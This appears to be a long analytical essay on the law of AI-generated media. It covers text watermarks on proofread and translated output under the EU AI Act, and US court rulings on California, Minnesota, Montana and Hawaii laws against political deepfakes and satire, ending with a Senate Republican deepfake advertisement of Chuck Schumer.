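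Editing software has an advantage over a platform because it has the picture from both before and after the edit. A second AI model could compare the two versions and estimate whether anything important had changed, which would probably distinguish most dust-spot removals from most face swaps. It would do worse with the lobbyist, whose importance depends on a denial that isn't in the file. The Commission wants a case-by-case assessment, but a provider has to make it automatically and without such context, so the simplest way to comply is to mark everything.

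### Watermarks on proofread and translated text

Article 50(2) also covers text, where the cautious approach caused a dispute within weeks. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would watermark their text worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method. A language model often reaches a point where several words would work equally well, such as "grey" or "overcast", and it normally picks one at random. With the watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can check whether the choices fit the pattern, and the check is more reliable for longer passages.

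Small-business users and writers objected, many of them on Reddit. They feared that people would take a watermark as proof that AI had written a text when they had written it themselves and only corrected it with Claude. One developer, Guillaume Meyer, released a tool to remove the marks. Some critics also argued that Anthropic was going further than the Act required. These critics were partly right, based on a comparison of the Commission's examples with Anthropic's own account, including its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

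| What the user asks for | Does the Act require a mark, on the Commission's reading? | Does Claude's output carry one? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling and grammar | No | Possibly, but often too faint to detect |
| Translate a text | No | Yes, throughout |
| Convert a file to another format | No | It can, as C2PA metadata for supported file types |
| Summarise a text | Yes | Yes, if it is long enough to detect |

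Proofreading, the case that worried people most, is the least affected, because nearly all the words are still the author's and the watermark can exist only in the few that Claude chose. Translation is the clearest mismatch. The Commission excepts it, presumably because a translation is supposed to preserve the meaning, but Claude chooses every word, so every sentence can carry the watermark. The watermark depends on how much of the wording came from the model, so if Claude reverses an obligation in a contract by adding the word "not", there is almost nothing to detect.

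Lilian Edwards, a specialist in internet law, defended Anthropic in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think* (2026). She pointed out that the exception means a mark "is not required" on lightly edited text, but does not forbid one. She argued that if the law allowed marks only on text written entirely by AI, it would no longer alert readers to text that AI had manipulated. She also saw no good alternative for text, because C2PA metadata, which she prefers for images, disappears when somebody copies a paragraph into an email.

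Her reading of the law seems right, but it does not resolve the writers' complaint. A watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a novelist who has her own book translated cannot use the mark to show which part of the work was hers. Edwards advises anyone whose reputation could not survive a watermark to avoid using Claude even for part of the work. That is a heavy restriction, given that the Commission does not think this kind of help needs marking.

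For now the marks do less damage than Instagram's label did, because ordinary readers cannot see them. According to Anthropic, only certain organisations can use the watermark detector, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers and educational institutions. But a university could do serious harm by mistaking a translated essay for a generated one. Edwards worries more about platforms, which might begin to treat a watermark, or the lack of one, as evidence that a text is deceptive or untrue. She cites a UK parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026 that found no major platform was yet filtering content by watermark.

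## One parody, two state laws: the Kamala Harris video in California and Minnesota

Meta may penalise users who fail to disclose AI. In 2024 California went further and let people sue over a missing label on a political parody. The video behind the law was by Christopher Kohls, who publishes political satire as Mr Reagan and had about 360,000 YouTube subscribers at the time. On 26 July 2024 he posted "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", a version of one of Harris's campaign advertisements with an AI imitation of her voice. The voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and said that President Biden had "finally exposed his senility at the debate".

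Elon Musk, the owner of X, reposted the video that day without mentioning that it was a parody. His post drew more than 100 million views, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). Two days later Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, wrote that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks. On 17 September he signed two. AB 2839 applied to people who distribute deceptive election content, and AB 2655 to the platforms that host it. Newsom posted that day that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal", according to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026).

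The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, says in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that he sued within minutes. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who shares political satire online, filed a separate challenge, which the court combined with his.

### What AB 2839 prohibited

AB 2839 applied to anyone who knowingly and "with malice" distributed an election communication containing "materially deceptive" content. Such content was audio or visual media that someone had intentionally created or modified digitally, so that a reasonable person would mistake it for "an authentic record" of what it showed. Like Meta's High Risk label, the definition did not require the use of AI.

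Content that showed a candidate saying or doing something invented also had to be "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate". Content that showed an election official, another elected official or voting equipment had to be "reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the outcome" of an election. The law applied for 120 days before any election in California and, except for depictions of candidates, for 60 days afterwards. Anyone who received the content could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only republished it.

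The California law exempted satire and parody only if they carried a notice that the material "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the notice had to be "no smaller than the largest font size of other text". The word "PARODY" in Kohls's title did not meet that requirement. His lawyers say that the bill originally exempted satire outright, and that legislators replaced that exemption with the notice requirement in coordination with Newsom's office.

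### Why the parody fell within the definition

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California temporarily blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled for Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert on 29 August 2025. By then California was arguing that their videos fell outside the law's definition, because a parody does not purport to be an authentic record. Mendez rejected this argument in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for genuine ones, and that the AI-generated voices made them appear authentic. The law did not require that a video fool anyone. He thought it would cover much digital parody, since parody works by imitating its target.

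California's own statements about the Harris video did not help its case. In 2024, its lawyers told the court that a voter who saw the video could have thought it was real. At the August 2025 hearing, they would not say whether AB 2839 covered the video, though Newsom had expressed no doubt that it did. According to X's lawyers, the state answered that the question could be argued either way.

Mendez's reading is open to question. He wrote that content need only appear authentic "in some respect", and he came close to treating realism as enough to meet the viewer test. But a viewer can find the voice entirely convincing without believing that Harris called herself a diversity hire. The law's structure does support him, because a safe harbour for satire would have had little purpose if satire could never meet the definition.

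To show that the law threatened them, the satirists had to argue that a reasonable person might take their jokes seriously, while the state had to argue that no reasonable person would, even though it had passed the law because of one of those jokes.

### The notice that would "kill the joke"

As a fallback, California argued that satirists could add the notice. Mendez held that requiring it was compelled speech and that the size rule made the requirement unduly burdensome. The notice had to be at least as large as the biggest caption, and parody advertisements often use large captions, so in many cases it would fill the screen. A mandatory disclaimer, he wrote, "would kill the joke". The state asked him to apply the more lenient test that courts use for campaign finance disclosures. He refused because satire is creative work and courts presume that speakers know best how to say what they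 want to say.

The state then suggested dropping the size rule and keeping the notice. Mendez had seemed open to something like this in 2024, when he wrote that sufficiently narrow labelling requirements might be constitutional. In 2025 he decided that a smaller notice would not make the law constitutional, because with the ban on deceptive content gone, jokes would need a label while serious forgeries, which are more dangerous, would not. This objection to labelling satire alone leaves open whether a state could require a modest notice on every realistic election deepfake, although any such rule would face the same demanding constitutional test.

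The EFCSN, the fact-checkers' network that wanted Meta to label comic deepfakes, had argued that a label does not spoil a joke. That depends largely on where the label is. Kohls put "PARODY" in his title, which left the video untouched. A notice across the picture is more intrusive, because part of the humour is that the voice sounds almost real, and the notice keeps interrupting that effect. Musk's hugely popular copy was unlabelled, so Kohls's example does not show that labelled satire spreads just as well.

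### Strict scrutiny and the Biden robocall

Both sides agreed that AB 2839 had to survive strict scrutiny, because it restricted political speech according to its content. Mendez also found that it discriminated by viewpoint. On his reading, the law would have allowed a forged video of a candidate pulling a child out of a river, because it made the candidate look good, but not one of the candidate pushing the child in.

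California first had to show a compelling interest. Mendez found that it had, accepting that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state may act against them. The state's best example was a set of robocalls before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, which used an imitation of Biden's voice to urge people not to vote. Its expert also gave evidence that deepfakes can change voters' choices or discourage them from voting, and that they are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counter.

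The state also had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive means, and there it failed. Defamation, privacy and copyright law already give people some remedies for harmful fakes. Mendez suggested several ways of narrowing AB 2839:

- cover only false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation;
- cover only demonstrably false statements of fact, such as the date or place of voting;
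- allow only candidates whom unprotected false speech has actually harmed to sue.

He added that the state could pay for public education about AI. The plaintiffs' expert also said that claims could be checked on a large scale with X's chatbot, Grok, and with Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to X posts. California had not shown that these alternatives would fail.

The robocall is weak support for AB 2839 because a much narrower law might have covered it. It was meant to stop people voting, while the Harris video mocked a candidate. But the narrower laws would leave gaps. Under the first suggestion, someone might have to prove that a voter stayed at home because of a fake, probably after the election. None of the three laws would clearly stop a forged confession to bribery released the night before a vote. The candidate could sue for defamation, but only after people had voted.

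Speed is therefore a serious argument for regulation, but not a particularly good one for AB 2839, because most lawsuits would also be too slow to stop a video that spreads faster than a correction. The law might have deterred some people from posting fakes, but the threat of a suit from any viewer could also deter satirists. The evidence of deception is disputed too. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), filed in the later appeal over AB 2655, asserts that California offered no evidence that such content had deceived any voter. That claim is hard to reconcile with the finding in the plaintiffs' favour that ordinary people had mistaken their parodies for real recordings.

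California had tried to avoid strict scrutiny by comparing AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits, but Mendez saw important differences. Defamation law provides a remedy for harm that has happened, while AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely". Fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie. Intent to deceive is not enough by itself, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the Constitution can protect even deliberate lies. The privacy group EPIC supported the state in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025). According to Mendez, the brief offered a closer comparison to laws against impersonating officials or misusing a person's likeness, but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

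### Who can say what harms a candidate?

Mendez also struck down the harm clauses as unconstitutionally vague, meaning that people could not tell what the law prohibited. He imagined a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might enrage some voters and delight the candidate's supporters, so whether it harmed her chances would depend on who saw it. Someone making the video would have to predict its political effect, which professional campaigners often get wrong.

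He took the state's silence about the Harris video as further evidence that the law was vague. This seems at odds with his earlier finding that the plaintiffs' videos would violate the law without the prescribed notice. Both could hold if the videos clearly met the definition of deceptive content but their effect on a candidate's chances was uncertain. The silence may also have been tactical, because the state's lawyers would have had to either admit that the law restricted parody or contradict the governor by saying that it did not cover the video. Still, satirists could hardly be expected to know whether the law covered the video when the state would not say.

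Mendez held the whole law unconstitutional, but his injunction protects only Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert from enforcement by state officials. Another satirist could cite the judgment in a new case, but it would not bind another judge. AB 2839 also allowed anyone who received the content to sue, and the order does not expressly stop such lawsuits.

### AB 2655 and the platforms

AB 2655 used nearly the same definition but applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. These platforms had to answer a user's report within 36 hours. If the reported content met the law's conditions, they had to remove it within 72 hours during the election period, or label it at certain other times. The law exempted satire and parody without requiring a notice, but did not define either term. A platform might have had no duty to remove Kohls's video, even though any viewer could still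 sue him under AB 2839.

X's lawyers gave the example of a five-second clip of JD Vance, then a candidate for vice president, posted by Harris's campaign account. Discussing the charge that Republicans are anti-union, Vance says "sometimes the shoe fits". The clip ends just before he adds "but not me and not Donald Trump". It is a cheap fake made entirely of genuine words, and it is unclear under the definition whether it counts as an authentic record of what Vance said.

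Mendez blocked AB 2655 on a different ground, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, in a ruling from the bench on 5 August 2025. This 1996 federal law generally prevents states from holding platforms liable as publishers of what their users post, and Mendez held that deciding whether to remove or label a post is a publisher's work. He did not decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment. His injunction protected X and Rumble, a video platform, and the state then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any service that Section 230 covers.

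He did expect the law to cause over-removal. The state, or a candidate or official who had reported a post, could take a platform to court for leaving it up, but the law provided no penalty for removing something harmless. California appealed in September 2025, arguing that AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial discretion because they must remove whatever meets its conditions. In March 2026 X answered that somebody still has to decide whether a post meets them. That reply is persuasive, since the state's own lawyers could not decide whether the Harris video met them. The appeal concerns only AB 2655, but Alliance Defending Freedom asked the court to rule against the law on First Amendment grounds too.

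### Minnesota's definition without a satire clause

Minnesota's law, passed in 2023 and amended in 2024, makes sharing some election deepfakes a crime. It defines a "deep fake" as a recording, image or other technological representation "so realistic" that a reasonable person would think somebody had really said or done what it shows, when they had not. Sharing one is a crime only if the person shown did not consent and the sharer knew, or should reasonably have known, that it was a deepfake. The law also applies only at certain times, originally the 90 days before an election. A state or local candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office.

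The law also requires an "intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election", which is different from an intent to deceive. This requirement does little to protect satirists, since many of them want to damage the politicians they mock. The law has no exemption for parody and no safe harbour for labelled content, so the definition itself has to distinguish jokes from forgeries.

Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican Minnesota legislator. On 9 February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held that Kohls lacked standing because he had not shown that the law injured or threatened him. The court reasoned that his videos "are not deep fakes under the statute" because he had labelled them as parody, which told viewers not to take the statements in them as fact. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to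 Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* quotes the decision at length.

Kohls also argued that the law would scare other people out of sharing his work and so reduce his income. The court noted that users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and that he had produced no evidence that anyone had held back or that he had lost money. These facts don't rule out such an effect, because people who decide not to share something seldom leave a record of it. But a general fear was not enough, and Kohls had to provide evidence.

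Franson did have standing, because the law "arguably" covered her post. She had reposted Musk's copy with no label or disclaimer, and the court thought a reasonable person could believe Harris had really said those things. She still failed to get the law suspended while the case continued, because she had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for.

The Eighth Circuit did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Kohls may still try to prove that the law harms him, and Franson may still win a permanent injunction. *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), by their lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, reports that the court refused to rehear the appeal and that the case was waiting for possible coordination with a separate challenge by X. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that the district judge dismissed X's Section 230 claim, the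 kind of argument that had defeated AB 2655, without addressing its First Amendment claim. The February ruling let Minnesota keep enforcing the law in the meantime.

Mendez's reasoning would apply only partly in Minnesota. His main argument about vagueness concerns the "reasonably likely to harm" clause, which Minnesota's law does not contain. The law may also cover flattering deepfakes meant to influence the result, which would weaken the objection that it favours one viewpoint. According to MediaPost's *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban*, Kohls and Franson argue instead that "realistic" and "reasonable person" are themselves vague. That is harder to argue, because American law uses the reasonable person standard in many other areas. Their stronger argument is probably that narrower laws could protect voters, particularly as Minnesota imposes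 criminal penalties.

Minnesota has also tried to show that correction cannot keep up with deepfakes, submitting declarations from two experts who both concluded that free speech was not enough to counter them. The district judge struck out Professor Jeff Hancock's declaration because it cited sources that ChatGPT had invented. The exclusion weakened the state's evidence but did not show that its argument was wrong.

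### When a copy loses its label

The two courts treated the same video differently although both laws use a reasonable person as the viewer.

| | California, AB 2839 | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer test | Would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person | A reasonable person would believe it shows real speech or conduct |
| Other main condition | Likely harm to a candidate or to confidence in the result | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result |
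| Satire | Exempt only with the prescribed notice | No exemption |
| Kohls's labelled video | Covered, according to Mendez | Not a deepfake, according to the Eighth Circuit |
| An unlabelled repost | Covered on the same reasoning | Arguably covered |

The two courts differed mainly over what the reasonable person sees. The Eighth Circuit considered the video together with the word "PARODY" and Kohls's disclaimer that its sounds or visuals were edited or digitally generated. Mendez focused on the imitation itself. California's law also prescribed exactly how satire must identify itself, so Kohls's own label could not qualify him for the safe harbour. Minnesota's law does not mention labels, so the Eighth Circuit could treat one as part of what a viewer would see.

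MultiState lists Minnesota among the states that ban deceptive political deepfakes even when they are labelled. A label still does not excuse a deepfake there, but under the Eighth Circuit's decision, a clear parody label can keep a video from counting as one. It is unsettled whether a small "AI-generated" tag would have the same effect.

This protection is easily lost. Kohls put the label in his post, and Musk's repost left it out, so the same video could become a deepfake under Minnesota law. The knowledge requirement also perversely makes the law easier to apply to someone who reposts the video as a joke without a label than to someone who believes it and spreads it as news, if both want to influence the election. The person joking knows that Harris never said those words, while the believer can be guilty only if he reasonably should have known.

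California's notice would have dealt with this problem better, because it had to appear in the video itself and would probably have stayed there when Musk reposted it. That is a stronger argument for the notice than the state's comparison with campaign finance. But a notice too large to miss ruins the parody, and a small one in a corner is easier to overlook or crop out. A brief notice at the end would interrupt the joke less, but anyone could trim it off, and many viewers would stop watching before it appeared. Franson's unresolved claim is about a copy that had already lost its label when she shared it.

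## Who decides what is satire: Montana's campaign mailers and Hawaii's disclaimer law

Montana's election deepfake law, passed in 2025 as SB 25, exempts satire outright, which California's and Minnesota's laws did not. But it does not define satire, and an official decides what qualifies after someone complains. In 2026, a political committee that had mocked three politicians waited about four months for that official to conclude that its images were satire.

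### What SB 25 prohibits

The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025) defines a deepfake as AI-made or otherwise digitally fabricated content that depicts a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter". The content must also either make a reasonable person think it shows somebody saying or doing something that "did not occur in reality", or give that person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" than the unaltered original would. Minor AI edits that don't change the meaning do not count as deepfakes.

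The ban applies to people "working in an official election capacity", a phrase the law does not define. They may not sponsor a deepfake of someone on the ballot if they knew or should have known it was a deepfake. The ban applies "within 60 days of the initiation of voting", but this wording does not make clear whether it continues after voting begins.

Sponsors can avoid the ban by adding a disclosure. Montana Code Annotated's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) prescribes a statement that AI has "significantly edited" the item and that it depicts something that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". Printed advertisements must carry the statement in bold type of at least 12 points, and videos must show it throughout. The law exempts satire and parody, news programmes that acknowledge the fake, broadcasters paid to air it, and many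 online services and platforms.

A candidate can sue for an injunction, legal fees and any proven damages, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages. A candidate can also complain to the Commissioner of Political Practices, who regulates campaigns in Montana. If the commissioner upholds a complaint, the sponsor faces civil penalties. The commissioner must refer a second upheld complaint for prosecution as a misdemeanour, punishable by up to six months in jail, and a third as a felony, punishable by up to two years in prison.

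### Pride flags and a gas pump

Dan Bartel, a former Republican state senator, is the treasurer of Accountability in State Government, the committee behind the mailers. The committee altered real photographs of two candidates in the 2026 Republican primaries, Jennifer Carlson and Eric Albus, to add pride flags and pronoun buttons. In the text, it accused them of voting to fund organisations "pushing woke nonsense". Drew reports in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* that the 2023 version of the funding bill passed the state House by 95 votes to 5, and that Bartel voted for it. His lawyer said Bartel now regretted the vote.

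A third mailer showed Representative Llew Jones at a gas pump that priced fuel at an "arm" and a "leg". KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) describes all three candidates as holding flags, but only two did, according to Drew's report and the committee's court papers.

None of the mailers carried the disclosure, and each drew a complaint. Carlson told Drew that the law allowed Bartel to lie about her or alter her picture, as long as he disclosed it. She called the undisclosed alteration a form of identity theft. Albus called Bartel hypocritical for attacking a vote he had also cast.

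Some of the mailers are easier to classify than others. Nobody thinks a gas station literally charges an arm and a leg, but politicians do pose with pride flags, and a Republican primary voter might well have taken the pride-flag pictures for real. Bartel's lawyers, Monforton and Schulman, wrote in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the committee's mailers regularly use "realistic" AI-generated content. A later press release from Schulman's firm, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, emphasised that the buttons were "oversized", which makes the pictures sound more like caricatures.

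### Four months to a finding

The dates below come from *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a page on AI Challenge Watch, which tracks lawsuits against state AI laws, and from the regulator's sworn account, *Declaration of Commissioner Christopher J. Gallus* (2026).

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Carlson complains to the commissioner, Chris Gallus |
| 29 April | Gallus writes to Bartel about her complaint; he wants a response by 8 May |
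| 6 May | Bartel and his committee sue Gallus, the state attorney general and a county attorney |
| 8 May | At the request of Bartel's lawyer, Gallus extends the deadline to 18 May, and later extends it again |
| 17 July | Bartel asks the court to suspend the law before the November election |
| 30 July | Gallus asks for an official response by 10 August |
| 10 August | Bartel's lawyer asks Gallus to dismiss the complaints or put them on hold |
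| 20 August | Gallus tells the court that the mailers are satire |
| 21 August | The court hears the case |
| 16 September | Judge Susan Watters rules for Bartel |

According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), Gallus found that the mailers used "humorous or outlandish images" to criticise voting records, that they "fall squarely" within definitions of satire, and that "further factual development is not necessary". These quotations come from Bartel's side, but Gallus confirmed the conclusion, telling KTVQ that the mailers had needed no disclosure because they were satirical. He promised to dismiss all three complaints.

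Schulman suggested that the state was trying to avoid a ruling it expected to lose. Gallus said the delay was due to the lawsuit and the newness of the law. Bartel's lawyer had also asked for more time, and Gallus reached his conclusion ten days after receiving a response. But if the mailers alone were enough to settle the question, he could have settled it in April rather than leaving the complaints open until after the primary.

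### How a speaker can lose by being cleared

A campaign has to decide whether its picture is satire before printing it, without knowing whether the commissioner will later agree. If the campaign is unsure, it can add a notice it considers false, drop the picture or risk a complaint. The person complaining is often the politician in the picture, who has a strong reason to deny that it is satire. Monforton and Schulman quote an appeals court's warning about an older Minnesota law, that opponents can file complaints "at a tactically calculated time" to divert a whole campaign. The Montana Commissioner of Political Practices posts complaints and letters online while the decision is pending, so voters can read an accusation long before he decides whether to uphold it.

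The accused may also have to explain ordinary editing. In May 2026 Gallus received a complaint about a video that showed Barack Obama in the same frame as John Fitzpatrick, a candidate for the Montana legislature. *Schreiber HD 76 Response* (2026) says the campaign made the images and audio without AI, and calls combining separate pictures "a technique as old as political advertising itself". The complaint may not have relied on SB 25, but that law's definition of synthetic media also covers other digital technology, so the absence of AI would not have been a complete defence.

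In a similar case in Colorado, State Senator Cathy Kipp complained about an AI-generated video that showed her as a grocery cashier. CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) covered the case in October. On 25 November, three weeks after the election, Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reported that a hearing officer had dismissed the complaint because the video was parody and satire. Two other deepfake complaints were still pending.

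Being cleared can be slow and expensive, but the evidence that the process silenced anyone is weaker. Bartel said in a sworn statement that the threat of more complaints was holding back his mailers for the November election, yet KTVQ reported in August that he planned to keep sending them. But Bartel is a former senator backed by a public-interest law firm, and a complaint would probably frighten some other people more. A volunteer facing the same letter and penalties might choose a less provocative picture.

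### The ruling in Montana

According to AI Challenge Watch, Watters held that Bartel and his committee could sue, and that Gallus's promise to dismiss the complaints did not end the case. Schulman had pointed out that the promise covered only the three old mailers. Watters found that SB 25 discriminated by content and viewpoint. Protecting elections was a compelling interest, but the law was not narrowly tailored to it, so it probably failed strict scrutiny, as California's law had.

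Her order is a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reports that it stops Gallus and the attorney general from enforcing the law against advertisements by Bartel and his committee. Watters limited the order to Bartel and his committee because of *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that restricted court orders that protect people who aren't part of the lawsuit. Other Montana campaigns still had to decide for themselves whether their pictures were satire.

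Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, defended the law on several grounds, which Monforton and Schulman quote and answer in their *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He argued that the mailers were clearly satire, so Bartel had nothing to fear, and that reasonable people could recognise a deepfake in "the vast majority of cases". Monforton and Schulman replied that the legislators who complained evidently disagreed with him. Knudsen also compared the disclosure to the sponsorship notices that the Supreme Court has upheld for campaign advertisements. SB 25's sponsor, Senator Janet Ellis, similarly told KTVQ that the law does not keep anything from being published and "just requires disclosure".

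The lawyers' answer on disclosure is persuasive. A sponsorship notice shows voters who paid, whereas Montana's notice is a judgement on the message. Their example is a planned mailer saying that a Senator Dunwell "voted to raise the gas tax". The official notice refers only to the invented scene, but a reader could easily conclude that the vote was invented too.

Their argument that SB 25 forbids only unflattering deepfakes succeeded in California but is weaker in Montana, because the definition also covers an intent to "otherwise deceive a voter", whichever candidate the lie helps. Watters still accepted that the law favoured one viewpoint, and according to the reply brief, Knudsen had not contested this.

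### Hawaii's disclaimer law

Hawaii's Act 191, passed in 2024, had no exemption for satire. Legislators had rejected requests for one, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented the law's challengers (The Washington Times, 2026). Satirists could still publish anything if they added a disclaimer saying that the media had been manipulated and showed events that "did not occur". In principle, a disclaimer rule spares officials from deciding what counts as satire and lets speakers know in advance that they are protected.

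The law covered "materially deceptive media", and *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026) gives the full definition. The term meant an advertisement, made with AI or other digital technology, that showed a person doing or saying something they had not, in a way that would convince a reasonable viewer. "Advertisement" included any communication supporting or opposing a candidate or ballot measure, except small items such as bumper stickers. It was illegal to distribute such media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects or of changing how people voted. The ban ran from February of each election year until the general election, about nine months.

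The condition about risk excludes very little. Almost everybody who posts about an election hopes to change how somebody votes.

The Babylon Bee, one of the satirists who defeated California's law, challenged Act 191 alongside Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics. O'Brien wanted to publish AI images of Governor Josh Green holding a sign reading "Satire and parody require labels", and of Donald Trump endorsing Green, a Democrat. Hawaii argued, as California had, that its law did not cover satire. Judge Shanlyn Park disagreed, partly because O'Brien's pictures would look remarkably like the governor. Hawaii had also never promised not to prosecute O'Brien or the Bee.

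Park ruled on 30 January 2026, three days before the ban was due to resume. Like Mendez, the judge in the California case, she accepted the state's interest in protecting elections but found the law too broad, and held that the disclaimer altered the satirists' message. Act 191 set an even lower threshold for harm than California's law, requiring only a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk, and its exemptions for broadcasters and other services treated some speakers better than others. Hawaii had avoided asking officials to decide what was satire, but the law still required them to judge what was likely to hurt a candidate, and Park found that this would depend on the "value judgments and biases" of the enforcing agency.

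Hawaii argued that the alternatives to its law would be far less effective. Its expert gave much the same evidence as California's about how deepfakes stay in people's minds and spread. The satirists' expert answered that written falsehoods do the same. Park held that Hawaii had not shown that correction or public education would work less well. She permanently barred enforcement of the law, as Calvert (2026) explains in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*.

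### Would a better-worded exemption have helped?

Knudsen proposed filling the gap in SB 25 with definitions borrowed from copyright law, under which satire attacks its subject through "irony, derision, or wit" and parody imitates for "comic effect or ridicule". These would probably protect Bartel's flags, but they could also protect a forged photograph of a candidate lying drunk in a gutter, since that invites derision too. A stricter definition could protect only jokes that most viewers would recognise. It would easily cover the gas pump, but it might exclude the flags and O'Brien's picture of Trump endorsing Green, which is funny only to people who know how unlikely that endorsement is.

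Satire and deception are hard to separate because satire describes what a speaker is doing and deception describes what happens to the viewer, so one picture can involve both. Montana's exemption depends on this overlap, since it protects "a deepfake" that is also satire. Better wording could settle more of the easy cases, but somebody would still have to judge the flags.

Changing the procedure would have helped Bartel more. Gallus needed only the mailers to check for satire, so he could have done it within a few days, before asking for a response. Checking first would remove most of the delay for anyone in Bartel's position, though candidates could still go directly to court and argue about satire there.

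Neither change would clearly have saved the laws. Montana's already exempted satire, and Watters still found it too broad. Most of Park's objections to Act 191, such as the vague risk of harm and the less restrictive alternatives, would have applied even if it had exempted satire. Clearer wording might have affected who could sue. The Eighth Circuit held that Kohls lacked standing because his labelled parodies fell outside Minnesota's law, and an unmistakable exemption might have prevented the Babylon Bee from suing in Hawaii for the same reason. Hawaii's law would then have stayed in force against everyone else until someone whose satire was less obvious challenged it.

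## Real quotations and after-the-fact jokes: the Schumer advertisement and the White House arrest photograph

Dan Bartel defended his Montana mailers as jokes. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, defended its deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, on the grounds that he had really said the words.

The committee posted the 30-second advertisement on X and YouTube on 17 October 2025, in the third week of a federal government shutdown. An AI-generated Schumer repeats "Every day gets better for us" and grins. A narrator then says the shutdown is making things worse across America "and Democrats love it".

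### What Schumer said

Schumer said the sentence on 8 October, in an interview in his Capitol office with the political news outlet Punchbowl News. The outlet published it in *Why Schumer thinks Dems have momentum* as text, without audio or video. He then explained that Democrats had long prepared for a fight over health care, and that Republicans had expected them to "submit in a day or two". He also called the shutdown "still a hard fight" and said that people blamed President Trump for the pain it caused.

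The committee therefore had some basis for its attack. Schumer was talking about his party's political advantage, and Punchbowl News described him as more bullish than ever about his strategy. But he did not say that he enjoyed the damage, which the grin and the narrator's last line imply. Republicans were already using the quotation against him without a video on 9 October, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

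The fake footage had a small, transparent mark in the bottom right-hand corner, with the committee's logo and the words "AI GENERATED". According to NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), YouTube added its own label to tell viewers that sound or visuals "were significantly edited or digitally generated". X had neither removed nor labelled the video when Bellan (2025) reported on it that day in *Senate Republicans deepfaked Chuck Schumer, and X hasn’t taken it down*.

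Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the corner mark was not a clear disclosure for people scrolling quickly. Joanna Rodriguez, the committee's communications director, answered critics that "these are Chuck Schumer's own words" and that the video let voters "see and hear how proud he is of his shutdown". Her second point undermines the first, because although the words were Schumer's, software generated the pride that voters could see and hear.

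### Is the advertisement false?

An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) described the video as "falsely" depicting Schumer making the comments on camera. Gizmodo, a technology news site, wrote that savvy viewers would probably not mistake it for a television news clip, because it looked rather like a film. Both descriptions can be true, because a video can show something that never happened and still be recognisable as staged. Neither establishes whether less savvy viewers would recognise this one.

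Meta's 2020 rule would not have covered the advertisement even if the imitation had been flawless, because it applied only to people who appeared to say "words that they did not say". A test based on words alone would also catch a less convincing fake while missing a more convincing one. In September 2025 Trump had posted an AI video in which Schumer says that nobody likes Democrats, next to the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, who is shown in a sombrero and moustache. The words were invented, but NPR considered such earlier fakes easy to spot. The advertisement was more convincing, although its quotation was real.

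Minnesota's and Montana's definitions are harder to apply because they cover conduct as well as speech. Schumer did say the sentence about every day getting better for his side, but he did not repeat it to a camera, grinning. The depiction is accurate if it only has to be true that he told somebody this, but not if the scene itself has to have taken place. Neither law specifies how much detail has to be true.

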